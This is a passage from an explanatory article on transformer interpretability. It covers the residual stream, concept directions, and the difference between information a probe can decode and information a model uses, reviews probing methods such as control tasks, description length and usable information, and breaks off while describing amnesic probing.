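# Probes, vocabulary lenses and causal circuit analysis: what each can show about the inside of a transformer

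## What is there to read inside a transformer, and what would count as explaining it?

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly every large language model in use today is one. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers compute. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterward, broadly either by reading information out of the vectors that the network produces on its way to an answer, or by altering those vectors and observing whether and how the answer changes. The two methods support different conclusions, and a good part of the dispute in the field concerns work that only read the vectors but drew a conclusion that required altering them.

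### From a prompt to a prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The walk-through below traces this prompt through a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

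The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. We assume here that each of the eight words is one token. An embedding matrix holds a vector of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary ($d$ is several thousand in a large model), and the model looks up the vector for each of the eight. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a version in which the starting vector also includes an encoding of the token's position. We write $h_0^t$ for the starting vector at position $t$. At this stage, the vector at "is" contains no information about Dallas.

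The vectors then pass through $L$ layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each of these computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_{l+1}^t = h_l^t + a_{l+1}^t + m_{l+1}^t$$

Here $h_l^t$ is the *hidden state*, the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$; $a$ is the attention output, and $m$ is the MLP output. The MLP's input state already includes the attention output, so $m$ depends on $a$. The superscript is omitted where the position does not matter. The running sum at one position is the *residual stream*. Later surveys credit this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

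Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q^t = W_Q h^t$, and for every position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k^s = W_K h^s$ and a value $v^s = W_V h^s$, where the $W$s are learned matrices. The match between query and key fixes how much position $s$ counts:

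$$w_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q^t \cdot k^s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head output at } t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v^s$$

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector. If a head's query at "is" matches its key at "Dallas", the head puts most of its weight on "Dallas" and copies to "is" what its value matrix extracts from the Dallas vector.

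The MLP processes each position independently. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix maps the state to a longer vector, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately (the simplest choice sets negative entries to zero), and the second matrix maps the result back to $d$ numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe an interpretation of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds the vector that the block adds when each pattern occurs. An MLP at the Dallas position could in this way detect the city and add something that stands for Texas, though whether a given model does so has to be tested.

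Before each block, and once more after the last layer, the model rescales the state to a standard size. This is layer normalisation; Llama 2 and others have a simpler variant, RMSNorm, that skips the step of subtracting the mean. The *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ then turns the final state at the last position, $T$, into one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

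$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L^T)\big)$$

If the model answers correctly, the entry for "Austin" is the largest. Newer models change some of the components, but they all keep the additive update. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLPs into many "experts", only a few of which run on each token.

That addition makes the network unusually easy to take apart. Since every block only adds, the final state is the starting vector plus everything that the blocks have written since:

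$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The unembedding is a linear map, so a researcher can split the logit for "Austin" into one contribution per head and per MLP, as Ferrando and colleagues do. The split is exact only if the researcher treats the scale of the final normalisation as a constant, because that scale depends on the whole sum. The split also covers only direct contributions. In a toy model with two layers of one head each, Ferrando and colleagues count four paths from the input to the logits: one direct, one through the first head, one through the second, and one through both in sequence. A head that adds nothing directly to the logit for "Austin" may therefore still affect it greatly, because later blocks process the head's output.

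*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. Hidden states are worth reading because any information about Dallas that affects the later layers has to pass through them. That information may not reach the vector at the last position, "is", until a late attention head copies it from the Dallas position, and a readout at "is" before then will miss it.

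### Concepts as directions

A hidden state is a list of numbers, and the individual entries rarely mean much. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that no operation on the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so one could rotate them all without changing the computation. Most methods look for directions instead. Saying that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ means both that the dot product $v \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in $h$, and that adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

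The idea is older than transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues took from recurrent networks in 2013. In those vectors, king minus queen was close to man minus woman, as if one fixed vector stood for gender. Even then, the finding depended on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions of this type but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

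In its full form the *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of concept vectors,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

with $\alpha_i$ the strength of concept $i$ on the input at hand. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) remarks that interpretability work often takes the hypothesis for granted, informally or without stating it. The architecture makes it plausible, since blocks add vectors to the stream and take their input from it through matrices. But the architecture does not require it, and counterexamples exist. Engels and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle. Merullo and colleagues could get from the state for a country to the state for its capital with a linear map, but the same approach failed for companies and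 their chief executives, and the difference tracked how often the pairs had occurred together in the training data.

The choice of concept also matters. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to recover whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy on the same model rose to 99%.

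A weaker version of the hypothesis holds that only some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute this version, because one can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". They propose stating the claim for one model, one location, one concept and one set of inputs at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same. So far, the proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift from layer to layer and are rarely quite at right angles, so pushing along one concept's direction can disturb another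 concept. Many of the methods in this field assume linearity, which may or may not hold in a given experiment.

### Decodable, used, and computed in a stated way

Unlike reading a state, an *intervention* changes an internal value partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. *Ablation* removes a component or direction by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value resampled from another input. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to a hidden state. *Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the one the model produced on a different input.

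Suppose somebody says that a model answers the Dallas question because it "knows that Dallas is in Texas and works out the capital from there". That sentence contains several claims that need separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that Texas is *decodable*, meaning that a stated readout recovers the name of the state from the hidden state $h$. Lee and colleagues define this exactly for linear readouts. A property is linearly represented at a location if, for some matrix $W$ and offset $b$, $Wh + b$ predicts it with an average error within a stated tolerance over a stated distribution of inputs. Accuracy on fresh prompts is sufficient evidence of decodability.

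Claiming that the model *uses* the information goes further and requires evidence from interventions. The output has to change in the specific way that changing the information should change it, since a large enough edit will spoil any answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the Dallas case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight production model from Anthropic. The study used "features", units that an auxiliary network had learned to pick out of the model's internal activity. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Because the new answer was the capital of the substituted state, this is much stronger evidence than the loss of "Austin" alone would be.

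A successful readout of Texas would not have been enough to show that the model uses the state to reach its answer. The model might have learned "Dallas, capital, Austin" as a single association, without using the state. Texas could still be decodable, because the vector identifies the city and the city determines the state. More generally, let $u$ be a direction that every later matrix $W$ maps to zero. Then, leaving normalisation aside, $W(h + \alpha u) = Wh$ for any $\alpha$, so changes along $u$ do not affect the output. A classifier trained on the hidden states can still detect $u$, because it has its own matrix. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one source of such unused information.

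*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this gap on the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about what correlates with what from questions about what changes when somebody intervenes. In its worked example, if the states at some layer predict whether the model will decline a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, because some other concept in an earlier layer could be driving both the states and the refusal. Collecting more prompts will not generally settle the question, because observational data leave the effects of interventions underdetermined for almost all causal models, according to a theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026).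 A researcher who has the weights can run the intervention, but this requires more experiments and often human labour to annotate the outputs.

The strongest claim is that the model runs a particular *algorithm*, which here means finding the state and then looking up its capital. The California swap does not establish this, because the model could give the same answers without looking anything up. The Texas direction might raise the logits of all things Texan and the word "capital" those of all capital cities, so that "Austin" wins because it gets both boosts. Replacing Texas with California would then also produce "Sacramento". Telling the two explanations apart requires varying both the state and the word "capital". If the boosts simply add, removing Texas lowers the logit of "Austin" by the same amount whether or not the prompt mentions a capital. If the model looks up the state and "capital"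 as a pair, the size of the drop depends on whether "capital" is in the prompt.

A natural guess about how a model works can be far off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both input numbers are clearly available to such a model, and it clearly uses both, because the right answer changes with either. A person might do the sum with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

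Evidence that a model runs an algorithm therefore has to be systematic. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, specify which part of the network carries each one, and check over many inputs that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. This correspondence is called *causal abstraction*. If a model does run the two-step algorithm, then it uses the state, so the information must be present, though perhaps in a form that no linear readout recovers.

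The field uses the same terms for these different claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as simply a subspace, and further evidence is needed to show whether it means anything. So saying that a model "has a Texas feature" may mean that the model uses information about Texas, that this information can be decoded from its activations, or neither.

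Each of the main families of methods developed around one of the claims. Researchers train *probes*, which are classifiers, on a fixed model's hidden states to show that a property is decodable. *Vocabulary lenses* turn an intermediate state into scores over the model's vocabulary. They also began as readouts, showing which word the model seems to be heading for at a given layer. The newest, the Jacobian lens, includes an average measure of how the state influences later ones, so it comes closer to measuring use. *Causal circuit analysis* intervenes on heads, MLPs and the connections between them to find a *circuit*, the subset of the model that carries out a particular task. Its experiments measure use, but its goal was always to find the algorithm. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers".

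## How does a probing classifier work, and what does its accuracy show?

A researcher could use a probe to test whether Texas is decodable at the word "Dallas". She could collect several thousand prompts that mention American cities, run the model on each, and save the vector at the city's name after, say, the fifteenth layer. She then labels each vector with the city's US state and trains the probe, a small classifier, to predict the label $y$ from the vector $h$, leaving the model unchanged. The probe's accuracy is the share of correct predictions on vectors she kept out of training. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the city's US state becomes easier or harder to recover.

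The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

$$q(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ has one row per label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q(y_i \mid h_i)$ over the labelled examples, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the right labels. An MLP probe has one or more nonlinear layers, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h))$, and can therefore detect patterns that no single matrix can. For a yes-or-no property there is an even simpler option, the difference-of-means probe, which needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the vectors for Texan cities, subtracts the average for all other cities, and uses the dot product of a new vector with the resulting direction as a score.

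If Dallas occurs in both the training prompts and the test prompts, a probe can score well by learning which label goes with the vector for Dallas. If she instead tests the probe on cities that don't occur in the training prompts, it can score well only if the vectors for Texan cities have something in common.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on word vectors that did not depend on context. In 2016, several groups began to train probes on the intermediate layers of networks. Among them, Alain and Bengio worked on computer vision and compared their linear probes to "thermometers used to measure the temperature simultaneously at many different locations". The comparison suggests that a probe's result depends on the hidden state and hardly at all on the probe itself.

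A probe can also recover more than a category. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which record the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They trained a matrix $B$ so that the squared distance

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\!\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

came as close as possible to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. In "greed can blind love", both "greed" and "love" depend on "blind", so the target for that pair is two. They reported that a suitable $B$ exists for ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, but not for their baselines. (ELMo is a recurrent network, and BERT is a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions.) Although $B$ is only a linear map, Hewitt and Manning fitted it to annotated trees. As with any probe, one can ask how much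 of the success is due to the fitting.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to answer this by giving the probe a task that the model could not have learned. In ordinary part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so that "love" might always count as a preposition. Knowing English does not help with this. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising the arbitrary tag. They defined the *selectivity* of a probe as

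$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences of annotated English, using hidden states from the first of ELMo's two contextual layers. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but the MLP learned the random tags almost as well. Since most words are not very ambiguous in part of speech, much of its 97.3% could have come from memorising a tag for each word.

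Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the MLP's accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Selectivity compares two different tasks, so it does not measure the share of the accuracy that is due to the hidden state. A probe that can memorise words may still pick up on grammar when grammar is useful.

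Another baseline keeps the real task but takes the hidden states from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word-level vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, which could mix information from neighbouring words but had learned nothing about how to do so. They then compared its hidden states with those from ELMo's two contextual layers:

| Hidden states | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
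|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the MLP probe, the untrained network is slightly more accurate than ELMo's second layer, but the second layer has the highest selectivity with both probes. Judged by accuracy alone, it might seem to have learned nothing about part of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe has more trouble identifying individual words from the second layer, so it has to rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar. This fits an earlier finding by Zhang and Bowman (2018) that untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones when the probe had plenty of training data, but fell well behind when it had little.

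*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control task measures only the probe. To get a random tag right, the probe first has to identify the word, and how easy that is depends partly on the model. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe scored 74.48% on the random tags and would have ranked as the least selective in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

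Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. One solution is to design the control around a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the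 probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers examined, and averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

### Does a hidden state hold more information than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that has learned the task and a hidden state that encodes it. They treat probing as a way to estimate *mutual information*, the number of bits by which seeing the hidden state $R$ reduces one's uncertainty about the label $T$:

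$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label before seeing $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. No probe can have an expected cross-entropy below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Better probes give tighter bounds. A researcher who wants to measure information should therefore use the best probe she can train, however complex it is and even if its selectivity is low.

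But the same framework casts doubt on the aim. Let $S$ be the sentence. The model computes $R$ from $S$ by a fixed rule, $R = f(S)$, so anyone who has $S$ can work out $R$, and adding $R$ to $S$ contributes nothing new. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(T;S) = I(T;S,R) = I(T;R) + I(T;S \mid R) \;\ge\; I(T;R)$$

because mutual information is never negative. This is the *data-processing inequality*. Computation can destroy information about the label but cannot create any, so a hidden state contains at most as much information about part of speech as the sentence does.

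The argument goes further if no two sentences produce the same $R$. In that case $f$ has an inverse, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from $R$, and the inequality applies a second time:

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;R) \;\ge\; I\big(T; f^{-1}(R)\big) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the extra assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. They ignore the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. They wrote about BERT, which uses the whole sentence at every position. In a decoder-only transformer, $S$ has to stand for the text up to the current position.

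This derivation does not require the network to be trained. A network with random weights will almost certainly satisfy the assumption too, and then each of its layers carries just as much information about part of speech as any layer of BERT. The amount of information about syntax in a layer is always the amount in the text, so we cannot learn anything about the model by measuring it.

In practice, probes do not come close to this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues trained MLP probes on the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on fastText, which assigns each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, the BERT probe reduced the uncertainty about part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and the fastText probe reduced it to 0.39. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of the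 eleven languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty where fastText left 0.23. Yet BERT's states must contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors, since one can in principle recover the word, and with it the fastText vector, from BERT's state. The BERT probe failed to extract some of that information, even though each estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should stop asking how much information there is and instead define *ease of extraction*, though they did not attempt a definition.

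### Measuring how easy a property is to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs to reach its final accuracy, as well as the accuracy itself. In its thought experiment, Alice has hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the states and labels are related in a clearly regular way, Alice and Bob can use that regularity to shorten the message.

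In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those examples. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both of them retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. The total length of the message is

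$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$ are the points at which the blocks end, $t_S$ is the size of the dataset, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label to which the current probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. In the experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time. A probe that is accurate after the first few hundred examples leads to a much shorter message than one that needs half the dataset, even if the two end up equally accurate.

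Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with an MLP of two hidden layers. On ELMo's word-level layer, below the contextual layers, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The code lengths were in the expected order, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer the difference was larger, with 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Sending the real tags uncompressed would have taken 53 times as many bits as those 96 kilobits.

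They also tried a second code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. The probe for the first contextual layer started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. It kept 55 and 35 when trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for probes small enough to be selective, whereas here training shrinks the probe automatically.

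Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the word-level layer, accuracy was higher for the random task than for the real one in eight of ten probe configurations, while description length was always shorter for the real task. Changing the random seed reversed the order of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy (97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% and 97.48% with another), but not by description length.

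Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, hidden states from the first layer of a trained ELMo gave 97.8% accuracy and those from a randomly initialised version 95.7%, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. The two types of code can rank networks differently. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the second layer of the trained network than for that of the random one (55 kilobits against 65), but the code that includes the probe's weights was slightly longer (56.8 against 54.3).

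Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information instead. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest expected loss that any member of the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

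Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to the true label, and $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input. The difference $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the *usable information*. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, computation can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from it, but it is practically useless to a normal reader until somebody decrypts it.

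The same can happen between two layers of a network. Suppose that a hidden state has two entries $a$ and $b$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that the label is whether they are equal. The state determines the label, so their mutual information is one bit. But a linear probe minimizes its expected loss by giving both answers a probability of one half for every input, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the product $ab$ and writes it to the residual stream, a linear probe can read off the answer, and the usable information rises to one bit. Xu and colleagues describe such increases as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that they do not, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. This disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem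 about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity.

This also gives a better reason for using simple probes. Researchers estimate linearly usable information by subtracting a linear probe's cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels, which is the same calculation as Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues treat the gap between a linear probe and a perfect one as estimation error, while Xu and colleagues treat it as part of what they want to measure. The result is then no longer a property of the hidden state alone, because usable information depends on the set $\mathcal{V}$, and description length, as Belinkov points out, depends on both the probe and the dataset.

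### Has the probe found the right property?

A signal that is easy to extract may not be the one the researcher was looking for. For example, many Texan cities have Spanish names, so a probe trained to detect whether a city is in Texas might respond partly to whether its name is Spanish. Its accuracy would still be high on any test set in which Spanish names and Texas go together. Neither control tasks nor description length would reveal the mistake, because the correlation between Spanish names and Texas is a real pattern in the data.

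A probe can rely on such a correlate even when the intended property is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions chosen to favour the probe as much as possible. They assume that the hidden state divides cleanly into features $z_p$, which derive from the intended concept, and features $z_m$, which belong to some other task, and that a linear classifier can get every label right from $z_p$ alone. They also assume that training finds the linear classifier with the largest *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Under mild conditions, an ordinary logistic probe approaches this solution with enough training. Even so, if $z_m$ predicts the label correctly for the examples nearest the boundary, the trained probe will give $z_m$ some weight.

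A small numerical case shows why. Suppose that a probe has to recover a person's gender from two features, one for gender and one for profession, and that there are four equally large groups:

| Gender feature | Profession feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + |
| 3 | −1 | + |
| −1 | −1 | − |
| −3 | 1 | − |

The sign of the gender feature always matches the label, while the sign of the profession feature matches it for only half the people, which is no better than guessing. But a probe that uses gender alone has a margin of 1, because two of the groups lie at that distance from the boundary. A probe that weights both features equally puts every group at a distance of $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training for the largest margin picks this mixed probe. It is 100% accurate on these four groups, as is the gender-only probe we wanted. Its errors appear only on new people, such as a person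 with the features $(0.5, -1)$, whose label is + but whose score is negative.

The flaw also matters when someone tries to remove a concept from a model by deleting the direction a probe has found, because this also deletes part of the correlated property. Kumar and colleagues tested this on natural language inference, sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets, and a synthetic task. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main task, the more of the main task's features the deletion destroyed, until the classifier was guessing at random.

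One can test how much a probe depends on correlates of a property by breaking the correlation in the data. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this for grammatical gender in Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. They took natural sentences, changed the gender of one noun, and adjusted the words that agree with it, so that "El programador talentoso escribió el código" became "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". They left the rest of the sentence unchanged, even when the result was odd, such as a man giving birth to six babies. Because each context then occurs with both genders, it no longer helps the probe predict gender.

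Probes recovered gender from representations of the whole sentence with more than 90% accuracy on the original sentences, but with only about 60% on the data that included the altered sentences, which Amini and colleagues describe as close to chance. The high score had evidently depended largely on context. Amini and colleagues also compared the two versions of a sentence and found that a small number of directions in the noun's own representation encode its gender, so the models do represent it. For the Texas probe, a comparable test would need Texan cities without Spanish names and cities with Spanish names in other states. Such a test would still not show whether the model uses the information.

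### What does a failed probe show?

Researchers used to read low accuracy as a sign that the information was missing. Hupkes and colleagues wrote in an early paper, quoted by Belinkov, that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". The argument from the data-processing inequality makes this very doubtful. If the text determines the property, and different texts produce different hidden states, then the hidden state contains the information and some function will recover it. Low accuracy shows only that the probes tried, with the labels and training data available, did not find that function.

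A probe can do badly because of its form, its labels or its training data, even when the information is present. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0% right, and an MLP with two hidden layers got 93.9%. The MLP stayed ahead after they tuned both probes for selectivity, and they concluded that a bilinear function could not extract some of the information about syntax. In the Othello model, linear probes did badly when the labels were black and white, but very well when researchers changed them to "mine" and "yours". The Turkish result for BERT shows that an MLP probe can also miss information that is certainly present if the probe has too little training data.

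When a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds, the model may have computed the property and stored it in a nonlinear form, or it may have stored only the information from which the MLP then computed the property. In the example with $a$ and $b$, an MLP could learn to tell whether the two are equal even if the model never compares them. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the simplest probe, adding complexity only where there is a reason to, and checking results across seeds and data splits. They also say that low accuracy cannot support the conclusion that the property is not encoded. A negative result is defensible only if it is stated for a specific class of probes, layer and training set.

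Sometimes we can tell from the architecture alone that a vector lacks certain information. In a decoder-only model, the vector at the first word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" would be the same if the prompt named Sacramento instead of Dallas, so no probe could use that vector to predict which city comes later.

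## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Even a Texas probe that passes every test for memorisation and misleading correlates does not show whether the model uses the state to find the capital. The researcher trained the probe after the model was finished, without using the model's answers. Belinkov notes that early work mostly assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. Linear probes seemed especially safe. Hupkes and colleagues, for instance, worried that a more complex probe might pick up features "that are not actually used by the network".

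### Models keep information that their task does not need

One way to test the assumption is to train a model on a task for which some property is useless and then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected the 69,652 pairs, from a training set of 392,702, in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since every sentence has the same tense, tense cannot help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same architectures on equally large random samples with mixed tenses. They built two more datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

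They then trained MLP probes to tell past from present using each model's sentence vectors. With one of the recurrent networks, the probe was 82.9% accurate if the network had trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% if it had trained on the past tense alone. Guessing would get 50%. Across four types of model and three properties, training the model on data that made the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training sentences.

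Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same recurrent network from random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, whether the task needed tense made little difference to the probe's accuracy, which was 63.8% when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 63.1% when it was trained on the past tense alone.

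In a further experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The task did not require tracking c, yet a probe could identify the strings that contained it with accuracy well above chance. In networks with fewer hidden units, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task stayed about the same. A plausible explanation is that training rewards correct answers and does not penalise extra information in a vector, so a network with spare capacity keeps it.

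None of these models was a transformer, and a language model that has to predict all kinds of text will use many more properties than a model with one narrow task. The experiments show that a probe can read a property with high accuracy even when the model doesn't use that property at all, but not how often this happens in a large language model.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, started with a trained model and removed the property from its hidden states. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, they reasoned, then its predictions should get worse without it. Their procedure had five steps:

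1. Collect BERT's final hidden states for 100,000 tokens, with a label for each, such as its part of speech.
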